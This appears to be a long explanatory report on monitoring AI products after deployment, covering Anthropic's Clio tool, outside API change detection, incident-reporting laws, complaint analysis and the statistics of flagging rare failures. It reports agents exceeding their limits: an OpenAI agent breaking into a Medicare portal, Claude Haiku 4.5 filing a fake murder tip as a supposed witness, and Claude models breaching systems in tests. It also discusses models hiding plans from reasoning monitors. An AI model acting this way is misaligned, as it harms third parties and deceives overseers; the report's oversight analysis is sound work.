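The analyst might see a group called "Answer questions about children's medicine doses" and its size, but nothing about the mother or her son.

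Tamkin and colleagues tested the accuracy of this process on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups, even though they counted anything that would identify a very small business or village as private. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that price, summarising 10 million chatbot conversations a day would cost about $4,900 daily, so cost need not be an obstacle.

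The privacy result applies to Clio as a research tool. When Anthropic looks for misuse, it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final check, and a small number of authorised employees can trace a group back to individual accounts. Investigators need this mode because a summary shows only that something may be wrong. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and then used Clio in this way to look for harms that its earlier testing had not anticipated.

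Neither mode is good at finding a single terrible conversation. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, and Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for rare behaviour, however serious, and cannot prove the absence of a problem. It may also miss someone who divides a harmful project among several companies' models, since each company sees only its own part.

### What outsiders have learned from Clio

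Anthropic has renamed the tool Anthropic Insights, and in 2026 it ran studies designed by three outside groups: the Stanford lab, a lab at Oxford and METR. Each study covered roughly 250,000 conversations, from Claude.ai for the two universities and from Claude Code for METR. Outsiders rarely get to examine live use of a frontier developer's products, and Anthropic believes these are the first public, independent studies of it by outsiders. But each group got only one sample from a fixed period in April and May, so none of them monitored the products continuously.

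The researchers received descriptions and counts, but no conversations. According to Anthropic's appendix to *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), its staff reviewed every description before sharing it and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study. Where a group described misuse, they withheld only accounts of how users had got around the safeguards. Withholding these accounts is sensible before publication, but an outside safety monitor would want to see them.

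According to the appendix, the published accuracy figures are for conversation topics. Anthropic had not validated the tool on questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, and advises researchers not to cite those figures in support of such results. If a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will name one, however small, and may describe ordinary agreement as "uncritical sycophancy". Two runs on the same data produce different groups. Each conversation goes into only one group, although about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

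These errors are hard to catch when nobody can look at the conversations. Anthropic removed one question from the Oxford results because it strongly suspected that bad phrasing had made the descriptions misleading. To estimate how common something is, Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories and using the open-ended groups to understand what each category contains.

For the chatbot that gives wrong doses, Clio could probably show how often parents ask about medicine. It would be much less reliable on how often the answers were wrong, because Claude would have to judge them and might have the same gap in its knowledge that caused the error. A monitor could have pharmacists check a random sample of these conversations, but it would then need access to some of the conversations themselves.

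Critics have challenged the privacy protections too. Before publishing the three groups' data, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to try to identify users from it. The team failed, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered private medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted. They argue that the Imperial audit did not adequately rule out their kind of attack. Anthropic considers such an attack on the real service possible, but too difficult to be worth the reward. The experiment leaked no real user's data, but it weakens the case for treating the summaries as safe to publish just because they have passed through several layers of filtering.

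### What anyone can test from outside

A tester can detect some changes to a released model without the developer's help by sending it the same question repeatedly and checking whether the pattern of answers has shifted. *Model Equality Testing*, a 2024 paper on which model an API is serving, statistically compares answers from a reference model with answers from the service under test.

Cost has made this kind of monitoring difficult. Chauvin and colleagues mention an earlier project that ran a set of benchmark questions on five models four times a day, and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method sends the model one letter, "x", and needs only one token in reply (a token is the word or piece of a word that a model produces at each step).

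Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a probability. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest of these, which carry far more information than the chosen token alone. The values fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, even when nobody has changed the model, so the researchers compare averages. They ask once an hour and set each period of 24 requests against the next. If aᵢ is the average log-probability of token i in the first period, bᵢ its average in the second, and n the number of different tokens that appeared, the size of the shift is

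S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A token whose probability falls from 50% to 18% contributes about 1 to the sum. The researchers flagged a change when S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for the same endpoint (an address at which a company serves a particular model). The second condition prevents constant alarms from endpoints that always fluctuate a lot.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten companies in this way for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, at 29 endpoints. Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same because the weights are public. They found no changes at the 19 OpenAI endpoints. At OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1, checking one endpoint hourly would cost 14 cents a year.

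The researchers call the changes "suspected" because they could not confirm them. They wrote to some of the companies about the earlier changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the two that declined, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

Only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities. A follow-up paper, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), describes a method that needs only the model's answers. The method looks for questions on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. With randomness at its lowest setting, a model gives the same first token every time for most questions, but for these it sometimes gives one token and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model tends to break the tie, so that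 only one of the two tokens still appears. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

An alarm of this kind shows that something changed, but not what changed or whether it did any harm. Either a new model or new server software can set it off. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that copies of the same model could appear quite different under the earlier kind of test, even when they came from a reputable provider, because they ran on different software.

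The tests can also miss problems. In August 2025, a server fault affected 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4's requests. If it struck at random, a tester who sent one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days, and one odd reply would have had little effect on the averages. Changes to an app's own instructions, like those that made Claude Code worse in 2026, may not appear in the API. A company that wanted to cheat could try to recognise the test questions and answer them with the old model. A company could also make the tests more expensive, perhaps unintentionally. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI began to require answers of at least 16 tokens from its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

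Public tests are most useful as a check on other evidence. If an embedded monitor has the developer's record of changes, it can compare each alarm from these tests with that record. An alarm with no matching entry suggests that the record is incomplete, or that something broke without anyone noticing. Either would justify a fuller set of safety tests that day.

### Where the data run out

The largest gap in Anthropic's studies is data from business customers. The three outside groups saw no data from Team, Enterprise or API accounts, and METR's sample of Claude Code covered only consumers who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Searches for misuse do cover part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API, but they exclude some organisations, including trusted ones with agreements that Anthropic will not retain their data. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to want such agreements,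 but their conversations may be among those where a mistake does the most harm. A monitor inside the developer could learn about those conversations only if the customer reported a problem.

Some employees use AI at work through their personal accounts. Rao and colleagues describe this as a problem for employers, who cannot see what their staff are doing. The developer can see these conversations but may count them as private use, so its figures could understate how much a profession relies on the system.

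When another company hosts a model, the developer may not know which version people are getting. Together AI redirected the Mistral model, for example, and a monitor with complete access to Mistral's servers would have found no record of the change there. To follow such a model, a monitor would also need agreements with its hosts. Most commercial hosts are at least identifiable companies with logs, unlike the people who run open-weight models on their own computers.

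The model's written reasoning could stop being a useful signal even if the developer keeps every record. In the second study by Chauvin and colleagues, two endpoints hid the reasoning from the customer, which defeated the test, though a host can still store reasoning it does not show. A worse problem would be reasoning that no longer reflects what drives the model's actions. A well-meaning developer might cause this by penalising the model in training whenever a monitor finds a bad plan in its reasoning. The model may then learn to leave the plan out of its reasoning and carry it out anyway.

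In earlier research, the UK institute argued that monitoring models could become harder over time, according to The Decoder. Rao and colleagues cite a forecast that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", such as a slightly weaker model or higher running costs, to keep agents open to monitoring. A developer under pressure from competitors will be tempted to avoid this tax. The resulting decline in monitorability could look like an improvement from outside, because a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning would find fewer bad plans. To tell the difference, the monitor would have to compare the reasoning with the tool calls and watch for agents that break rules without first writing anything suspicious.

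## What do malfunction notices add?

Even if a hospital's contract stops the developer from keeping its conversations, the hospital can still report that the chatbot told a nurse the wrong dose. A malfunction notice like this can give a monitor details that telemetry rarely records, such as what the nurse did with the answer and whether a patient was harmed. It may also be the first sign that the answer was wrong.

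*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. This gives one estimate of how much automated monitoring misses, but the incidents were faults in running a service. The share may well be higher for bad advice, because software detects a crashed server more easily than a plausible wrong answer.

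### From a wrong dose to a warning

Someone has to notice a chatbot's mistake before anyone can report it. Suppose the chatbot on a pharmacy chain's helpline tells a father to give his four-year-old an adult dose of an allergy medicine. He asked because he didn't know the dose, so he is badly placed to judge the answer. If the child sleeps for most of the next day, the father may blame the allergy. A pharmacist would see the error at once if she happened to read the conversation.

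If she does, and rings the father in time, she then has to decide whether to report it. She has already solved the problem, she has a queue of customers, and she may not know whether to tell her employer, the developer or a regulator. Her employer may worry about lawsuits. Near misses like this one can easily go unrecorded because nobody was hurt. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries collect them systematically, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

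If she does write a report, it may say only that "the bot gave a dangerous answer about children's medicine". The pharmacist probably doesn't know any of the details the developer needs. To find the conversation, the developer needs at least the time and the account, and preferably the exact question and answer. To find the cause, it also needs to know which version was running and what the pharmacy chain had changed in its own instructions.

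Whoever receives the report then has to classify it, perhaps as medical advice, child safety or a factual error. A colleague who later searches under one of the other labels won't find it. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, offers several classification schemes because reasonable people may classify the same event differently. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these schemes to the whole database.

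Removing duplicates is hard. The father, the pharmacist and the chain may all report the same answer, which should count once. But three families who got the same wrong dose are three cases, and a clerk who merges them will hide how far the fault has spread. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives a real example. A State Department official said Anthropic had told the department that a model under test submitted 20 visa applications through its public form, one in May and 19 in August. Those applications could be counted as one incident, two or 20.

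An investigator may then find that the developer has already deleted the conversation. Even when the investigation succeeds, the developer may fix the fault for the pharmacy chain that complained but not tell other customers who use the same model for similar questions.

The losses at each step multiply. If the chatbot gives 1,000 wrong doses in a month, and people notice one in ten, report one in five of those, and include enough detail in half of the reports, the developer receives ten usable notices. These fractions are invented, but under-reporting is well documented in medicine. Ten notices may be enough to find the fault, since an engineer needs only one good example to reproduce it, but they are a poor guide to how many children got the wrong dose.

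### What the law makes companies report

Governments have begun to require reports of the most serious failures. The four main sets of rules differ widely in what they cover.

| Rules | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What is made public | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority | Nothing automatically | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
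| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches such as theft of a model's weights | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically | 2 August 2025, with enforcement of the underlying duty from 2 August 2026 |
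| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" of one of four kinds | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an appropriate authority | Anonymised annual summaries, from 2027 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same definition as California's | 72 hours | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office | 1 January 2027 |

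Article 73 usually won't cover general-purpose chatbots, because it applies to systems in uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or assessing borrowers. An amendment has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). The code of practice is more relevant to a product like ChatGPT. Signing it is voluntary, but it sets out one way to meet the Act's binding duty to report serious incidents involving the most capable models.

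California's four reporting triggers are narrow. A developer must report if unauthorised access to a model's weights leads to death or injury, if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or if the developer loses control of a model and someone is hurt or killed. It must also report if a model deceives the developer to get round its controls, provided this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage.

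So if the four-year-old died after his father followed the chatbot's advice, California's SB 53 would probably not require the developer to report it. A developer following the EU code would have to report it within ten days of learning that the model was involved. New York would treat the case as California does, because its legislature adopted California's definition in place of an earlier one based on at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage.

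*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the governor had requested, recommended "adverse event reporting" with a broader purpose than the law's. The reports would show what harms arise as people adopt AI, including risks that existing regulators could address. The narrower law is defensible, because an emergency office that received every complaint about a chatbot would soon have too many to read. But the office will learn almost nothing about ordinary malfunctions, which affect far more people than the catastrophes that the law describes.

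In October 2026, the White House also began requiring AI companies to disclose and fix security incidents, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In its statement, the White House called this a national security obligation but, according to Aydogan, did not mention penalties or a means of enforcement.

### What anyone can look up

Most of the reports companies must file will stay confidential, so the public depends on incident databases and what developers choose to publish.

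The AI Incident Database accepts reports of alleged harms and near misses from anyone, and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that searches the news instead. Its record *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), dated 1 September, has an AI-written summary and an explanation of why the event counts as an incident. The summary mentions three organisations whose systems Claude models entered between April and July 2026. Eight days after the record's date, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January, which a news search could not have found earlier.

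These databases are good for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but they are much less useful for following one product, because most entries are news events involving AI of any kind. For example, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, looked up what was then the latest entry in the AI Incident Database and found a story about police in New Orleans using banned facial-recognition software. The harm came from the decision to use the software, whether or not it worked properly. A malfunction that never makes the news may not appear, and the entries don't show how often a system is used, so they can't be turned into a failure rate.

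Developers can say much more about an incident because they have the logs. OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour in September 2026. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026) put the total at 19 by mid-October, most of them from May or June. These cases concern misbehaving agents, so they are little help in estimating how often ChatGPT gives the public a bad answer. OpenAI also decided what to publish, and a company with no published cases might have safer agents or might not have looked for incidents.

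Developers also leave out information for good reasons. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the organisations that the company's models affected, partly because the organisations asked not to be named and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It gives less detail about each case for the same reason. Readers learned from an official who spoke to reporters that the visa applications had gone to the State Department.

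The best argument for publishing is that one company's notice can prompt another to check its own systems. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July 2026. Anthropic then searched its own past tests and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* on 30 July. OpenAI's own review after the break-in found the breach of an Australian government website. All of these incidents came from testing or training, but a report about a released chatbot could prompt the same kind of search. A developer that learned of wrong doses in a competitor's product could ask its own chatbot the same questions that day.

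### Turning complaints into an evaluation

Aggregated individual reporting, first proposed in 2025, is a way to evaluate one system from many people's experiences of it. Anyone the system affects can send a report, including people who never used it, such as a user's relatives. An administrator combines the reports over time and looks for patterns, some of which lead to action.

The administrator of a reporting scheme can be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider such as a charity or regulator. Dai and colleagues describe a scheme run by a hospital system for an AI tool that writes up medical appointments. Staff report errors in free text and attach the tool's draft and a history of their edits. If the reports suggest that the tool often makes mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule, the hospital can warn its clinicians and give the developer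 a specific problem to fix. They also imagine OpenAI collecting ChatGPT transcripts with users' notes, and restoring an earlier version if the reports revealed dangerous sycophancy.

Unlike Clio, this method uses only experiences that someone chose to report. It also differs from a bug bounty, which pays people to find faults that the company usually fixes one by one. Whoever administers aggregated reports may do nothing about a single bad answer, but act when forty people describe similar ones.

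The calculation can be simple. Suppose parents asking about children's medicine are 2% of a chatbot's users but send 10% of the reports. They report five times as often as the average user. But the number of reports per user is the product of two things:

reports per user = failures per user × chance that a failure leads to a report

The chatbot may fail these parents five times as often as it fails other users, or it may fail them no more often and worried parents may be five times as likely to complain. The reports give the administrator a reason to investigate, and a sample of the parents' conversations could show which explanation is right.

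There is some evidence that the public would report things that developers overlook. Dai and colleagues argue that users' posts on social media were essential to exposing the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in April 2025. They also cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, in which posts about using it for therapy, companionship or emotional support appeared to increase substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. An observer could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. OpenAI later admitted it had neglected this kind of use. Without a figure for total use to compare them with, however, the posts could not show how common it was.

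Social media also favours faults that are funny or outrageous. Sycophancy affected nearly everyone and made for entertaining screenshots. Dai and colleagues want a permanent reporting channel for faults that lack this appeal and affect few people, such as an error in doses for children with kidney disease. The reasons for the proposal are sound and similar schemes have succeeded in other fields, but it has no track record in AI. Dai and colleagues knew of no public scheme for an AI system in mainstream use that met their definition.

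### Two notices that took nearly three months

Two incidents from 2026 show where delays occur when a notice is late. On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It had failed to get non-public data from one government body, so it turned to a website of Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, says the agent broke into a statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

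A month later, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On one page, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form as if it were a witness. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to remember someone near the street named on the page, according to Anthropic's account in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it from submitting forms.

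| Step | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | 19 June | 18 July |
| Developer finds it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 28 September, 72 days later |
| Developer tells the agency | 10 September, at least 29 days later | 7 October, 9 days later |
| Agency confirms it | 15 September, 5 days later | By 9 October, 2 days later |

In both cases, most of the delay probably came before the developer knew about the incident. A deadline, the usual legal remedy, would not have shortened this part because it runs only from when the company discovers the problem. Under a 15-day rule, OpenAI would have had to write to Services Australia at least two weeks earlier, while Anthropic would have met the deadline despite a total delay of 81 days. In any case, neither incident clearly fits any of the four triggers in SB 53.

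After finding the breach, OpenAI waited to notify the agencies because it wanted to finish its investigation and give them a detailed account. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) reports that OpenAI now says it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its models' unauthorised access and for its own response. The EU code deals with such delays by separating a short first report from later, fuller ones.

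Services Australia also lost time. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 in the morning in an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and saw the message nearly 36 hours later. Information Age reports that the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but according to Bot Mutiny the agency first asked the company for details on 22 September. A developer and a government that expect more of these notices could agree on a contact who answers at any hour.

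In Philadelphia, the police website marked the false tip as spam and never forwarded it. This saved detectives from wasting time on it, but also meant that no one at the department had a reason to ask who wrote it. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and then found it in the site's records.

Neither case involved a member of the public using a released product. OpenAI's agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so the breach is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT might do such a thing. The Philadelphia case is closer to public use because Anthropic sells Haiku 4.5 to businesses and developers, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). A customer could easily write instructions with the same gap, but few would send an agent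 to random websites and tell it to find something to do there. One false tip in a test also isn't enough to estimate a rate for ordinary use.

The difficulty of discovering harm to third parties does carry over. Users may complain when a chatbot gives them a bad answer, but an agent that causes trouble for a stranger's website may give its user exactly what they wanted, and the stranger may not know that an AI was involved. OpenAI and Anthropic found these two cases because they had kept searchable records of their own tests. OpenAI's review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. If a customer runs an agent on its own servers, the developer may have only part of the record, or none. Discovery could then take longer, although a released product also has many more people who might notice something odd.

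### Checking a notice against the logs

An outside group without access to the developer can collect notices and ask questions about them, but it can't make the company answer. In a letter published by Rep. Casar's office, members of Congress asked Anthropic whether anyone had noticed unusual traffic before the company discovered its summer break-ins, whether anyone had collected the network logs, and who was responsible for reviewing them. They had already asked the first question in August, and Anthropic's reply had not addressed it.

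An embedded monitor with access to the records could use the pharmacist's complaint to find the conversation and confirm that the chatbot gave the wrong dose. It could then search for similar questions from people who never complained. This is the most valuable step because it recovers some of the cases that complaints miss. If the search finds 40,000 questions about children's doses that week, the monitor has a denominator for the error rate, and it could check a random sample of the answers instead of relying on complaints.

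The logs can also show that the product was not at fault. A user may have edited a screenshot, left out an earlier message in which he asked for an adult's dose, or used a different company's chatbot. A monitor that can dismiss such notices quickly has more time for the others, and a developer has less reason to treat every complaint as an attack.

The best real evidence that an outsider adds value comes from Anthropic's security tests, though this again doesn't involve a released product. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three break-ins. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, which was going to investigate the incidents independently. They contained a fourth break-in,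 carried out by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic, not METR, discovered the fourth incident, and might eventually have found it without any outsider. But its first search had seemed good enough for a public announcement, and the gap appeared when staff had to put the records together for someone else to check. A continuous monitor would make staff do this regularly, provided it could ask how the company chose the records and what it had left out.

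Outsiders can also send notices themselves. On 3 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had gone beyond the permitted scope of a cybersecurity test, which had begun on 25 July. The institute was running the test, so it had the records and didn't have to wait for a victim to complain. OpenAI has since called for clearer procedures for reporting and escalating such incidents.

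After a company has fixed a fault, the original notices are useful for testing the fix. Anthropic built a tool to detect and block the kinds of behaviour it disclosed in October. Slashdot quotes the company as saying that the tool blocked every case in the company's report. That is the least one would hope for, since Anthropic already knew about those cases. A monitor could hold back some notices while the developer builds its fix, then see whether the fix works on them.

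The monitor would have no logs to consult for the hospital whose conversations the developer doesn't keep. The hospital itself would have to save the exchange, remove the patient's details, and send it with the time and product version. The developer could make this much easier by adding a button that packages this information when a nurse reports an answer, but the nurse would still have to notice that the dose was wrong.

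## How does a monitor tell a real problem from noise?

Suppose the chatbot on the pharmacy helpline belongs to a service that holds 10 million conversations a day, and one conversation in 100,000 goes seriously wrong. The service averages about 100 serious failures a day, with perhaps 85 on one day and 115 on another by chance alone. A monitor has to find enough of these failures to estimate the rate, notice when the rate changes, and work out why.

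### Why most flags are wrong

Nobody can read 10 million conversations, so the monitor starts with a safety classifier. Suppose it catches 90% of serious failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other conversations. Each day it produces

real flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90

false flags: 9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

share of flags that are real: 90 / 10,090 ≈ 0.9%

Harmless conversations outnumber failures by 100,000 to one, so more than 99% of the classifier's flags are wrong even though it is right about 99.9% of conversations. Doctors have the same problem when they screen healthy people for a rare disease. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) makes this comparison when describing the company's search of live ChatGPT traffic for people in distress. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it gave no false-positive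 rate. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would be enough to produce that figure even if no message showed such signs.

Tests of detectors can understate the share of flags that would be false in real use, because failures are often far more common in the tests than in real traffic. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), between 97% and 99% of a detector's flags on AI agents were correct, but 87% of the test runs were failures. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUROC of 0.88, which sounds good. If attackers hijacked 2% of agent runs, 7.6% of its alerts would be correct, and if they hijacked 0.1%, only 0.4% would be.

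The share of alerts that are correct also depends on how closely harmless traffic resembles attacks. At the 2% rate, 11.7% of that detector's alerts were correct when the other runs were plainly benign, but only 3.9% were correct when those runs were hard to tell from attacks. A monitor therefore can't assume that a developer's test result will hold for a hospital's conversations, which may include many alarming but legitimate questions about overdoses.

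A second, slower model could check all the flags. If it kept 95% of the real ones and 1% of the false ones, about 86 real and 100 false flags would remain, so nearly half would be real. But this assumes that the two models make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a pharmacist who quotes a dangerous dose to ask about it.

### Which conversations should people read?

Suppose the monitor's pharmacists and doctors can read 500 conversations a day. They will find four or five failures a day if they pick at random from the flagged conversations, but about one every 200 days if they pick at random from all traffic.

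The difference matters most when the failure rate changes. If it doubles, the classifier produces 180 real flags a day instead of 90, and the readers start finding nearly nine failures a day. A good statistical test would detect the increase in two or three days, compared with about five years if the readers used 500 random conversations a day. Counting the flags without reading them wouldn't help much, because the daily total would rise by only 90, and it already varies by about 100 from day to day by chance.

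But people who read only flagged conversations will never see what the classifier misses. Suppose an update makes the chatbot, in one conversation in 1,000, calmly advise someone in ordinary language to stop taking a prescribed medicine. That would be 10,000 failures a day, and a classifier built to spot other dangers might flag none of them. Someone reading 500 random conversations a day would find one about every two days. Random reading is much less likely to catch rarer failures. If a month of reading turned up no failures in 15,000 conversations, the rate could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 5,000, or 2,000 failures a day.

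The monitor can combine the two approaches by giving every conversation some chance of selection and suspicious ones a higher chance. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind at Pinterest. The system monitors users' content rather than an AI model, and estimates what share of views goes to images and videos that break the rules. Each sampled item is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with a 1 in 25 chance counts as 25 items. This keeps the oversampling of risky content from inflating the estimate.

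For the same number of labels, Pinterest's risk-weighted samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples weighted only by views. Weighting too strongly by risk can make the estimate less precise, however. In a simulation, moderate weighting narrowed the margin of error by about 46%, but very strong weighting made it 2.9 times as wide as moderate weighting did. This happens because very strong weighting leaves a few items with almost no chance of selection, and those items count very heavily when they are selected.

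The chatbot's monitor would soon have this problem. If its staff read 400 of the roughly 10,000 flagged conversations and 100 of the rest, each flagged conversation they read represents about 25, and each unflagged one about 100,000. A single failure among the 100 unflagged conversations would therefore add about 100,000 to that day's estimate. The monitor should search for similar conversations before trusting that estimate. It could also read more of the conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold, where many of the misses probably are.

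The example assumes that the classifier catches 90% of failures. A real monitor would have to measure that rate on failures it had found without the classifier. Estimating the rate to within six percentage points requires about 100 failures, and at one every 200 days, collecting them would take 55 years. Malfunction notices are a faster but biased source. The monitor can run the classifier on the conversations that pharmacists complained about and count how many it flags.

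The readers make mistakes too. OpenAI found that clinicians judging ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When software labels the conversations, false alarms especially distort the measured rate of rare failures. Dobi and colleagues show that when one item in 1,000 is a violation, a labeller that wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000 will produce an apparent rate roughly double the true rate.

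One remedy is to have a model judge every conversation and people check a random sample, using selection probabilities fixed in advance. The monitor then corrects the model's average by the weighted average difference between the human and model judgements. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends this audit as the default when there is money for human labels. If those labels are right, the estimate is unbiased even when the model's judgements are poor.

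### Complaints without a denominator

A monitor that has notices but no usage records, for example because a customer keeps its own conversations, can't calculate a failure rate. But it can check whether one kind of complaint makes up an unusually large share of the notices about one product. Medicines regulators do this with reports of side effects and call it disproportionality analysis. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*, applied it to Britain's database of suspected drug reactions.

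Here are some invented notices about the chatbot's newest version and the versions that other customers still use.

| | Wrong medicine dose | Any other complaint | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | a = 30 | b = 970 | 1,000 |
| Other versions | c = 90 | d = 8,910 | 9,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is

PRR = [a/(a+b)] / [c/(c+d)] = (30/1,000) / (90/9,000) = 3

Wrong doses make up 3% of complaints about the new version and 1% of complaints about the others. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Use of Statistical Signal Detection Methods* (2006), a consultation draft, also gives a formula for the margin of error. The standard deviation of the ratio's natural logarithm is

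s = √(1/a + 1/c − 1/(a+b) − 1/(c+d))

which is 0.21 here. To get the 95% interval, the monitor divides and multiplies the ratio by e^(1.96s), which gives roughly 2.0 to 4.5. The agency's draft looked further at a combination of drug and side effect if the lower end was at least 1 and there were at least three cases. It said that no universally accepted threshold existed.

A PRR of 3 does not mean the new version gives three times as many wrong doses. A version that failed twice as often in every way would produce twice as many complaints of every kind, but its PRR would stay at 1. The PRR can also change when the chatbot's answers about doses stay the same. In the table below, wrong doses remain 1% of complaints about the other versions.

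| What happens to notices about the new version | Wrong-dose notices | All notices | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| A television story prompts 60 more people to report wrong doses from earlier months | 90 | 1,060 | 8.5 |
| The 30 notices turn out to describe only 10 incidents | 10 | 980 | 1.0 |
| Faster replies halve the number of other complaints | 30 | 515 | 5.8 |

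Publicity can have an even larger effect than in the second row. In 2017 New Zealand switched 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. Before any news coverage, the national reporting centre received an average of six reports a month of bad reactions to it. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, found that the number of reports rose to 79 a month while television news was covering patients' complaints. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 a month to 24.

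The researchers attribute the increase largely to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. A story about wrong doses would affect a chatbot's users differently. It would prompt them to check answers they had already received, but it couldn't change those answers. Their notices might all be accurate even though the failure rate had never changed.

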